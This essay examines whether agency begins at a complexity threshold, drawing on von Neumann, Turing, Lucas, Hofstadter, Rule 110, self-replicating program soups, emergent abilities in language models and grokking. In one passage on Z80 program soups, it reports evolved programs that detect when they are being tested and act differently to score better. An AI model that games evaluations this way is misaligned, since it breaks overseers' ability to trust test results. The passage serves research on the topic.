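Von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture given in September 1948, resolved the conflict with a design. He imagined large numbers of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, floating in a reservoir. Machine A reads a description and builds whatever it describes. Machine B copies descriptions. A controller, C, has A build the machine described and B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the assembly of A, B and C is given a description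 of itself, it builds an exact replica, including the description.

The design works because the machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. An English sentence can do the same thing:

Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks: "Print two copies of the following, the second in quotation marks:"

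Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine can also build something extra, F, if its description includes F. A random change to the description of F passes to the offspring and does no harm to reproduction, whereas a change to the description of A, B and C, the parts that build, copy and control, is usually fatal. He concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can probably build only simpler machines, and that machines above it can build ones as complicated as themselves or more so.

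Von Neumann gave a rough figure for the minimum in lectures in Illinois in December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). By "complication" he meant how involved a thing's operations are, or its "potentiality to do things". But he thought a minimum would exist even if one simply counted parts, and he guessed that it would be in the millions with one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

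The figure depends heavily on what the parts can do. The sentence above reproduces itself in 22 words only because its reader already knows English and can print. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts as capable as whole organisms would remove the question by definition. His design shows that some machines can reproduce, but it does not prove the other half of his conclusion, that every machine below a certain size must build simpler ones. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved that half within a formal theory, in which most systems produce offspring of strictly lower rank and only those above a threshold rank can avoid doing so.

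A growing crystal is very simple, yet it also makes more of its own structure. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann regarded this as trivial, and required that offspring also be able to inherit mutations. Lecture notes from Binghamton University describe his threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. So only above this threshold can a line of machines keep or increase its complexity over the generations. A machine above it may have no more of a mind than one below it, although its descendants might eventually acquire one.

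### Chain reactions of ideas

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing responded to an objection he took from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On this view, a machine given an idea responds briefly and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing compared minds to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance will very probably keep growing. He thought that most human minds are "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are "supercritical" and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He considered animal minds very definitely subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

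In this comparison, let k be the average number of new ideas that each idea leads to. If k is below 1, a single idea leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) ideas, counting itself. That is 2 ideas when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small, smooth change in k can turn a process that dies out into one that grows without limit. Starting from one idea, the average number of new ideas per round after 500 rounds is about 0.007 when k is 0.99 and about 145 when k is 1.01.

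But k isn't a measure of complexity. Size matters in a pile because a larger one loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, but Turing didn't say what corresponds to size in a mind. A three-line program that answers every sentence with two longer ones has a k of 2, but its output isn't a theory. Applying the test requires first defining what counts as a new idea. The critical point also can't be where agency begins, since Turing estimated that most people are below it. He himself described the comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

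His practical proposals didn't call for a complicated program either. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, and he hoped the child's brain would have "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) to imitate a person well in typed conversation. Most of the complexity would then be in what the machine had stored, as it is in the matchbox machine.

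### A mind of its own

Lucas discussed the atomic pile after arguing that no machine, however complicated, could be a complete model of the mind. His argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A consistent formal system is a set of axioms and rules that never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed that for any such system that can express simple arithmetic, one can construct a sentence in it that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in this system". The system can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas held that every machine is a formal system in physical form, so for every machine there is a truth that a person can see and the machine can't produce. Engineers could add that truth to the machine, but the enlarged machine would have a new unprovable sentence.

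The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that people can see only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. Lucas (2003) later replied in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind must first vouch for its consistency. A person can then trust that the machine is consistent and conclude that the sentence is true. This seems to give the person an unfair advantage, because a second machine given the same assurance about the first could draw the same conclusion.

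Lucas accepted much of Turing's pile analogy. He agreed that complexity often introduces differences in kind, and said that above a certain level a machine might cease to be predictable even in principle and "begin to have a mind of its own". It would also have to do things that its makers hadn't programmed and that people recognised as intelligent, rather than as mistakes or random shots. But it would then no longer be a machine in Lucas's sense, because he used the word only for systems that we can understand through the operation of their parts, where each part either follows a fixed course or chooses at random between fixed options. On his account, building such a system out of valves and relays would be another way of creating a mind, besides having children.

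Lucas placed the critical point where explanation in terms of parts fails, but he gave no reason to think that adding parts would ever bring this about. A computer with a billion switches, each following its rule, is as fully determined as one with ten. People lose the ability to predict what a computer will do long before it has a billion switches, but only because of their own limits. Lucas's definition of a machine also protects his main thesis from any possible counterexample, because he would not call an artefact a machine if it matched a human mind. This doesn't settle whether such an artefact can be built.

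### A symbol for oneself

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Hofstadter argued that a self is a pattern that arises when a system represents itself. His basic unit is the symbol, a structure in the brain that becomes active when a person perceives or thinks of a particular thing. One example is the "Eiffel Tower symbol" (Numéro Cinq, 2010). Simple creatures need only a few symbols. The strange loop arises when a system gains a symbol for itself, "I" (Congdon, *Book Review I Am a Strange Loop*, 2025).

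Hofstadter also described a sudden change in human evolution, writing that a "spectacular evolutionary gulf" opened when human category systems "became arbitrarily extensible" (quoted in Intertwingled's *I Am Not a Strange Loop*). Cass, who reviewed Hofstadter's book for *IEEE Spectrum*, explains that if a system can always add another symbol, it can eventually add one for the loop itself.

Hofstadter modeled this on Gödel's theorem. Gödel gave every formula a number, so that a formal system's statements about numbers could also be statements about its own formulas. The mathematics has a real threshold. Arithmetic with addition alone is too weak for the construction, and in 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it. Gödel's argument works once multiplication is included, even in Robinson arithmetic, a weak system with only seven axioms.

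Hofstadter's step from mathematics to selves is less secure. Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* criticises him for moving between two ideas, the unlimited range of human thought and awareness of oneself. A mind that can think about anything can think about itself, but a system that refers to itself may have a very narrow range. Gödel's sentences refer to themselves without being conscious. A robot vacuum cleaner that marks its own position on a map of the flat arguably has a symbol for itself but few other symbols. Physics Today's *I Am a Strange Loop* questions the analogy between Gödel's loop and the brain, on the grounds that Gödel's loop closes because a statement at the highest level is about the lowest level, whereas in the brain the highest level reflects on itself.

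*Physics World* also finds Hofstadter undecided about whether animal minds differ from human ones in degree or in kind. He wrote that a dog's soul is considerably "smaller" than a human one, which suggests a difference in degree, but a gulf between them suggests a difference in kind. Both claims can hold if dogs have a modest, fixed stock of symbols and humans have one that can grow without limit. Fixed stocks differ from each other only in size, while having no limit is a difference in kind. Hofstadter's view would then be that souls in general vary continuously, but the human kind begins at a threshold.

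### How little universality takes

According to Numéro Cinq, Hofstadter meant "unlimited" in the sense of Turing's universal machines. If so, we can ask how complex a machine has to be to cross this threshold. A universal machine can imitate any other machine, even one of twice its size and complexity, by reading a description that contains the extra complexity. Von Neumann remarked in his lecture that this looks impossible at first.

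Rule 110 is one of the simplest systems known to be universal. It applies to a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

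The bottom line is the number 110 written in binary. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule can carry out any computation. The proof requires an endless row, which somebody has to fill with suitable patterns that repeat for ever on both sides of the input. A row that starts as all zeros stays all zeros. The process never halts, so an observer has to recognise the answer when it appears.

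An even smaller example is a Turing machine with two states and three symbols. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, and what it writes and where it moves next depend only on its state and the symbol in front of it, so six instructions define this one. In 2007 the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram offered $25,000 for a proof that it was or wasn't universal, and Alex Smith, a British undergraduate, won by proving that it was. This result is more heavily qualified, because the machine never halts and its endless tape must start with a pattern that never repeats. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that such a loose definition would admit machines that plainly aren't universal. Smith's defenders replied that a process too weak to be universal can write the starting pattern, so the machine's universality doesn't come from the pattern. On the traditional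 definition, which requires a finite input on an otherwise blank tape and a machine that halts, the smallest known examples are a little larger. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published one in 2009 with six states and four symbols, which needs at most 24 instructions.

The threshold of universality is real, because many machines fall short of it whatever their input. Rule 0, for instance, turns every cell to 0 and can compute nothing of interest. But its table has eight entries, the same number as that of Rule 110, which is universal. In this family of rules, a universal program is no longer than any other.

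In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication. If so, brains are on the same level as turbulent air, and there is no higher level of computation at which minds could begin. Wolfram therefore finds more truth than most people do in the saying that the weather has a mind of its own. The principle is a conjecture. The proof for Rule 110 supports it but covers only one of the 256 rules in its family.

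Even if the principle is true, it concerns what a system could compute given the right input, and systems with the same potential can do very different things. A digital thermostat may contain a chip that could run any program ever written if it had enough memory, but it runs only one, which switches a heater on and off. Universal machines also differ enormously in how much time and memory they need for the same task. A threshold theorist can therefore accept everything proved about Rule 110, but has to put the threshold somewhere other than universality and show that something changes there. The threshold could be in the program a system is running, or in how much the system stores and how quickly it uses what it stores. Hofstadter, for example, would have to require that a system actually form and use a symbol for itself, since Rule 110 could simulate a machine that did so if given a suitable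 starting row.

### Autonomy and undecidability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to prove that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable, and that this undecidability, rather than "mere complexity", separates autonomous systems from the rest. A class of questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers all of them correctly. Turing's example is whether a given program will ever stop running.

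Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal state depends on more than its immediate input, its actions come partly from its own internal logic, and it both senses and changes its surroundings. Azadi then supposes that such an agent aims to achieve arbitrary goals. The agent could use its surroundings as the tape of a universal Turing machine, reading and writing symbols there. Predicting whether it will ever reach its goal would then sometimes mean predicting whether a program will stop, which no general procedure can do.

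A household thermostat seems to meet the three conditions. It has one bit of memory, follows its own rule, and senses and warms the room. Yet it can't imitate a universal machine, because its rule is fixed. Azadi avoids this difficulty by choosing a rule that runs a universal machine, which the three conditions allow. This shows that some autonomous agents are universal, but not that all of them are. The assumption about arbitrary goals doesn't show this either, unless the agent can also achieve those goals. If it can, and the goals include carrying out any computation, then the agent is universal by assumption. Pursuing many goals doesn't require that ability, since a dog does so without being able to carry out every computation.

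The proof also requires an unlimited environment. If a deterministic agent and its environment together have a finite number of possible states, they must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat. An observer with enough time could follow them until that happened and determine whether they ever reach any given goal. Azadi acknowledges that real systems have finite resources and leaves the matter to future work.

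Azadi's formal definition of computational irreducibility also has a problem. Wolfram uses the term for a process whose outcome nobody can find much faster than by running it. A clock is reducible, because one can find where its hands will be after a billion seconds by dividing by 43,200, the number of seconds in twelve hours, and taking the remainder. Azadi's definition requires the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input to be about as large as the running time. But the process is itself such a program, so this length hardly grows however long the process runs. Taken literally, the definition would exclude every fixed program whose running time grows without limit, including Rule 110, which Azadi gives as an example of irreducibility. The definition should compare running times, as Wolfram's informal version does.

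Undecidability also doesn't separate agents from computers, as Azadi wants it to. He maintains that artificial intelligence can't have genuine agency, however complex it is, and cites Jaeger, who also draws a sharp boundary between agents and all existing computers. But a computer with unlimited memory is the standard example of a universal machine, and so of undecidable behaviour. To exclude computers, Azadi adds other requirements, including that an agent direct energy towards maintaining itself. That requirement concerns how a system is organised, and it would exclude computers without any appeal to undecidability.

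### Unpredictable programs

Azadi's theorem is that autonomy implies unpredictability. The reverse claim, that unpredictability implies autonomy, would be much harder to defend. Turing reported writing a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried. The program illustrates well his argument that people could fail to find the laws behind a system's behaviour even if it had them, but nobody would say that the program wanted anything.

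Someone who had a copy of Turing's program could predict its answers by running it. Rule 110 is hard to predict even though everyone has the program. Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is as hard as any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. If many processors working in parallel could predict it drastically faster, they could also solve all those other problems drastically faster, which most computer scientists think is impossible. This is strong evidence against a dramatic shortcut, though it doesn't prove that there is no shortcut at all.

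Von Neumann suggested a related way that complicated systems might differ in kind from simple ones. What a simple device does can usually be described more briefly than its wiring, but he thought the opposite might be true of the parts of the brain that handle vision. One can describe how to recognise a triangle, then triangles with curved sides, then triangles with gaps in their sides, but the list grows longer and it becomes less clear what belongs on it. A wiring diagram of the visual brain might be the simplest account of what it means for two things to look alike. This change is plausible, but it isn't confined to complicated systems, since the table for Rule 110 is also far shorter than any list of the patterns it produces.

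An agent can be predictable. A woman who always hands in lost wallets is no less an agent because her friends know what she will do. An observer who can't predict any of a strong chess program's moves can often still be sure that it will beat a beginner. Reaching a reliable result by unpredictable means is better evidence of goal-seeking than unpredictability alone, but it doesn't require much complexity. Nobody can predict the minute when a thermostat will switch the heater on next January, but the room will still be close to 20°C.

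### Thresholds that only keep things out

The LessWrong commenter who proposed a threshold for agency wanted one because otherwise even electrons might count as agents. Critics could therefore call the threshold ad hoc. If a theorist says that agency begins at a million parts only because anything smaller seems too simple to be an agent, the theorist has restated an opinion about thermostats without explaining why they aren't agents. Similarly, a country may have good reasons to set its voting age at eighteen, but nobody thinks that a person's judgement changes overnight on that birthday.

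The best reply is to name a change that people can detect without first deciding which systems are agents. A physicist can find the critical size of an atomic pile by counting neutrons. An experimenter can test for von Neumann's threshold by checking whether successive generations of machines get simpler, and researchers can look for such a change in self-replicating programs. If a threshold found this way excluded thermostats, their exclusion would be an empirical finding.

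A defender can also argue that a threshold that is vague today may, with time, lead to a good theory. Von Neumann admitted in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that his claim would stay vague until somebody defined complication properly, and he thought nobody could do this before studying some critical examples in detail. He pointed out that physicists had to discuss the simplest mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy.

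But the examples have to be able to count against the proposal. The LessWrong commenter's observe-orient-decide-act loop gives people something to look for, though a thermostat passes unless "orient" has its stricter meaning. That meaning might be justified, for example by showing that systems with a model of themselves can do things that others can't. If the only reason for it was to exclude the thermostat, the charge would apply again.

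## Sudden transitions observed in programs and neural networks

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and his colleagues reported that the random code they observed began to reproduce after a sharp transition, which anyone can detect without first deciding which programs are agents. Other researchers have reported sudden changes in neural networks, but they disagree about how many of these result from how performance is scored.

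### Programs that start to copy themselves

The experiment begins with a "soup" of thousands of strings, each made of 64 random bytes. The computer picks two strings, joins them end to end and runs the 128 bytes as a single program in BFF, a variant of the tiny programming language Brainfuck. A BFF program reads and writes on the same string that holds its code, so code from either string can overwrite itself or the other string. When the program stops or reaches a limit on the number of steps, the computer cuts the joined string in half, returns both halves to the soup and picks another pair. The experiment doesn't reward strings for anything they do.

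Agüera y Arcas explained in Nautilus' *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024) that very little happens at first because only seven of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so an average string contains fewer than two instructions. In one of his earliest runs, imperfect replicators arose almost at once, and strings that copied themselves completely appeared abruptly after about six million interactions. The number of operations per interaction rose from a few to thousands.

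The researchers detected the change by compressing the soup. Random strings hardly compress, but a soup full of copies becomes much smaller because one string and a short instruction to repeat it describe most of the contents. The change also happened when they switched off random mutation, and in several other programming languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a processor used in many 1980s home computers.

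Compression shows when replicators have taken over, but not when the first one appeared. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, separated the two events by testing single strings. The test runs a string next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five generations. After nine such trials, a string counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes have reliably stayed in place. Over 100 runs of the soup, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions.

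Knierim and colleagues then looked for replicators without a soup by generating random strings and testing each one. Each interaction in the soup can change two strings, so 2.5 million interactions correspond to testing 5 million strings.

| Source of the strings | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
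| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place a program's two heads exactly 64 bytes apart. The heads then start at the same point in each of the two joined strings, which makes an exact copy much easier.

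Knierim and colleagues, who include Agüera y Arcas, concluded that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way of finding replicators. This revises the argument of *Computational Life*, but the faster methods rely on people knowing which bytes are instructions. With all byte values equally likely, random generation needed about six times as many strings as the soup. Changing one byte in a hundred at a time, roughly the rate of change in the soup, needed 440 million strings. Useful bytes had become more common in the soup without anyone specifying which bytes were useful.

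But replicators need interaction to take over. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that combined copied fragments beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, a little later under tight limits, but couldn't spread through the soup.

A simple calculation, which is not from either paper, explains much of the suddenness. Suppose a soup has 8,192 strings and each takes part in one interaction per round. A replicator overwrites its partner whenever it comes first in the pair, which is half the time. Starting from one replicator, the average number grows to 1.5 after one round, 2.25 after two and about 58 after ten. Replicators fill 99 per cent of the soup after about 30 rounds, or 120,000 interactions. That is about a twentieth of the average wait for the first replicator to appear, so a graph of the whole run shows a long flat line followed by a steep rise.

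The sudden transition therefore requires each copy to lead, on average, to more than one further copy, but it doesn't require a large increase in the complexity of any program. Turing borrowed this condition from the atomic pile and applied it to ideas, which he had no way to count. Experimenters can check it in programs by counting copies.

Computing power alone isn't enough for replication either, although von Neumann's self-reproducing machine was also a universal computer. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) designed a universal system that provably cannot support self-replication. Like Rule 110, it is a row of cells that follow a fixed local rule, but moving "heads" do the computing. Each head leaves arrows on the cells it visits, and halts if it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. A single head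 can carry out any computation, but heads can't pass information to each other, so no pattern can keep producing active copies of itself. Nobody yet knows whether Rule 110 supports self-replication. Replication has a boundary, but where it falls depends on how the parts can affect one another as well as on what they can compute.

### Copying without pursuing a goal

Agüera y Arcas wrote in Nautilus that the code in a soup of replicators is "obviously purposive", meaning that people can take it apart and work out what it does. A harmful mutation can stop a replicator from copying itself, whereas random bytes have no function to lose. He also counts mobile phones as purposive, because people can call them buggy. A corkscrew would qualify too, so this is a much weaker kind of purpose than adjusting one's behaviour to reach a goal.

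A replicator may have no feedback. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each. The first replicators to dominate were chains of instruction pairs, each of which copied two bytes into the partner program's memory. These replicators had no loop and didn't check whether a copy was correct.

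Cicala and colleagues tested whether replication and problem-solving would evolve together. They divided the population into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. A program that got three test inputs right became more likely to interact, though a long running time reduced this advantage. A program that failed had a 30 per cent chance of interacting. Success only gave a program more chances to interact, and it still had to copy itself.

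The number of solved tasks fell as the first replicators spread, because their copying code filled all 32 bytes. It rose again when a more compact replicator took over. This replicator copied a whole block of memory with a single Z80 instruction, which left most of its bytes free. When the researchers built copying into the system so that programs no longer had to do it themselves, the population solved more of the harder tasks.

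The harder solutions also depended on easier ones. When the whole population worked on one polynomial at a time, it solved at most 15 of the simplest, even though 32 times as many programs worked on each one. The 32 small groups did far better as long as about one interaction in twenty could involve a partner from anywhere in the population, because programs that had solved an easy polynomial could then spread to a group working on a harder one. So replicators took over suddenly, but the later abilities developed through intermediate steps.

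In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently in tests than in interactions. One of the processor's registers, a small store for a number, held the input during a test and zero during an interaction. Some programs checked this register and halted early if it wasn't zero, which saved running time in the test without interfering with copying. This became more common as the researchers raised the penalty for long running times. A program of 32 bytes can therefore respond to its circumstances, much as a thermostat does. But this behavior evolved through selection over many generations, so it doesn't show that any single program learned from experience.

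### The claim of emergent abilities

The best-known claim about sudden change in neural networks concerns language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Their average prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more computation. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected abilities that seemed to break this pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance on tasks that test such an ability stays near chance up to a certain scale, then rises well above chance.

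One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later did better than chance with 540 billion.

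Wei and colleagues did not think an ability needs a fixed number of parameters. They said better training data might lower the number, and the arithmetic test already had different thresholds in GPT-3 and LaMDA. They also warned that some scoring methods could make gradual improvement look sudden.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo generalized this warning in 2023. Their central claim was that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025), while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change. For example, if a task has ten steps that must all be right, and a model has the same chance p of getting each one right, its chance of success is p¹⁰.

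| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Between the first two rows, accuracy per step rises by 15 percentage points and the success rate by 49. The curve of p¹⁰ is continuous, but as *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out, such a curve can look like a jump when researchers have tested only a few points along it. Both measures are accurate. Somebody who needs the whole task done has good reason to care about the last column, but would be wrong to infer from it that the model had gained a new ability between per-step accuracies of 0.80 and 0.95.

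Wei and colleagues had found something similar in six of their tasks, where the loss improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they argued that the lack of partial credit couldn't fully explain the jumps, because they also occurred in classification tasks, where a model only has to choose an answer.

A pass mark can have the same effect in those tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes a test that records only whether an underlying score is above a threshold. Suppose a model's scores on many questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the pass mark is 50. If the average rises from 45 to 55, the share of passes rises from 16 to 84 per cent.

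### Which jumps survive a change of measure

Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might not be artefacts. By their count, 8 per cent of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, remained emergent. The dispute has since shifted to jumps like these.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, by accuracy and by two continuous measures. These were the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. With four options, assigning 25 per cent to each gives a Brier score of 0.75, while assigning 70 per cent to the correct answer and 10 per cent to each of the others gives 0.12. All three measures began to improve markedly once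 the model's training loss fell below a certain value.

This is evidence that continuous measures don't always remove the jump. But the study plotted performance against loss rather than model size or computation. Late in training, each reduction in loss usually takes more computation than the last, so a bend that is sharp when plotted against loss may be more gradual when plotted against computation.

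Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that both sides had largely overlooked, which is that a model's abilities depend partly on chance. The starting values of its parameters and the order of its training examples are random, but developers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating this 200 times for each size. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between.

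As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. Suppose a successful run scores 90 and a failed one 0, and the share of successes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four sizes. The average rises steadily from 18 to 36, 54 and 72, but a laboratory that trains one model of each size may well see 0, 0, 90 and 90. Habituation in the single-celled *Stentor* showed the same pattern.

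To check that this wasn't another effect of scoring, Zhao and colleagues replaced "all digits correct" with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any single digit. The two groups remained. They also found a real minimum size. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two "heads" per layer (units that each combine information from different parts of the input), and networks with a single layer failed however wide they were. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph based on single runs would put the threshold too high.

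Their experiment with real language models supports a narrower conclusion. They took a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10 per cent of the mixture was MMLU, some runs ended near zero and the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The models near zero had failed to answer in the required format. The two groups were also visible in the loss, so the split was real, but much of it reflected whether models had learned to answer with a letter, not whether they had learned the subject. A version with three times as many parameters learned the format in every run.

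Researchers still disagree about how common such jumps are. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers a re-analysis of thousands of models in which the researchers describe some abilities as both emergent and gradual. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts much of Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism but reports discontinuities in internal measurements of small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a continuous score, questions of similar difficulty and different prompts, and whether anything inside the model changed before the visible jump.

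### Gradual change behind a sudden result

Delayed generalisation, or "grokking", is the clearest example of an internal change that precedes a visible jump. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022. It happens in a single network during training, so model size plays no part. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes three stages: the network quickly memorises its training examples, makes no visible progress on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets almost all of them right.

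A common test is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 60 + 70 gives 17 because the count starts again after 113. Researchers train a network on some of the 12,769 possible sums and test it on the rest. The network may answer every training sum correctly but do badly on the others, then improve on them thousands of training steps later, as *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes.

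Neel Nanda and colleagues examined networks after this change and found that they had learned to add using trigonometry. Each number corresponds to an angle on the clock face, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start. The network can get the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate ones, through identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b.

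Once researchers knew what the finished mechanism looked like, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the mechanism had grown gradually while test accuracy was flat. Accuracy rose sharply when the mechanism was complete, and training then removed the parts of the network that stored memorised answers.

A penalty on large parameters, known as weight decay, helps to explain why the network changes methods. Memorising requires larger parameters with each additional example, while the trigonometric method needs parameters of about the same size for any number of sums. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict two new effects, which they then observed. A network that has already generalised can go back to memorising if researchers continue training it on too few examples, and a network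 trained on an intermediate number may generalise only partly.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse* argues that no earlier account of grokking had identified one quantity that causes the change, predicts it in advance and has a stable threshold across tasks. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether the change is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, like freezing, or a slow relaxation like that of glass. A sharp curve alone can't settle this, so physicists usually check whether a change becomes sharper as the system gets larger.

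These internal measures are hard to use for detecting the start of agency, mainly because researchers usually work them out from a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. They could do this for clock arithmetic because they knew what a correct method would have to calculate. Nobody has a comparable description of a finished mechanism for agency, so researchers don't know which internal quantity to track.

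### What a jump in performance says about agency

A pocket calculator gets every three-digit addition right, and hardly anyone considers it an agent. A jump from 0 to 100 per cent accuracy in addition therefore can't mark the start of agency, even if the jump appears on every measure. Zhao and colleagues found a real minimum size, but it applies to adding long numbers with one kind of network. Self-copying starts in programs of 32 bytes. Neither result suggests a general complexity threshold for agency.

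A more relevant test would measure how well a system reaches goals, but its results could jump for the same reason as in the ten-step task. If a project has 100 steps that must all go right, raising the accuracy per step from 95 to 99.9 per cent raises the success rate from 0.6 to 90 per cent. The system could become steadily more reliable at each step, yet someone who saw only the final results might think the ability to pursue long goals had appeared suddenly.

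These figures assume that the system can't repair a failed step. Suppose a system with an accuracy of 0.80 can detect a failed step and retry it once. Its accuracy per step rises to 0.96 and its chance of completing ten steps from 11 to 66 per cent, although it is no better at any single attempt. This jump has a different cause from the earlier one, which is that the system now uses feedback, like a thermostat and unlike a timer.

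An experimenter can't tell from the success rate alone which of the two changes has happened, but could find out by introducing an error halfway through the task. A system that used feedback would correct the error, while one that had only become more accurate would carry on.

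## Definitions of agency and their verdicts on simple systems

A thermostat corrects deviations from a set temperature, yet most people hesitate to call it an agent. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about thermostats since the 1970s, at first over whether they have beliefs.

### What a thermostat believes

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy defended the claim that even thermostats have beliefs. He gave a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or whether the heat is on, and none about its own beliefs.

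McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and said he chose the example partly to provoke. Ascribing beliefs is more useful with large programs. Someone with a complete listing could in principle simulate the program and its surroundings, but the simulation might be a billion times too slow. If a shared computer does not run a user's job, it may be quicker to ask whether the system "believes" that the user has used up his quota.

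He had found such language useful at home too. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether a thermostat there wrongly believed the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. The system couldn't detect this failure, so it couldn't report it.

McCarthy wrote in a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that having beliefs is "not primarily a matter of complexity", because cars are more complex than thermostats but it is hard to find beliefs or goals to ascribe to them. He also preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to account for a system's behaviour, which means ascribing none to a stone that does nothing.

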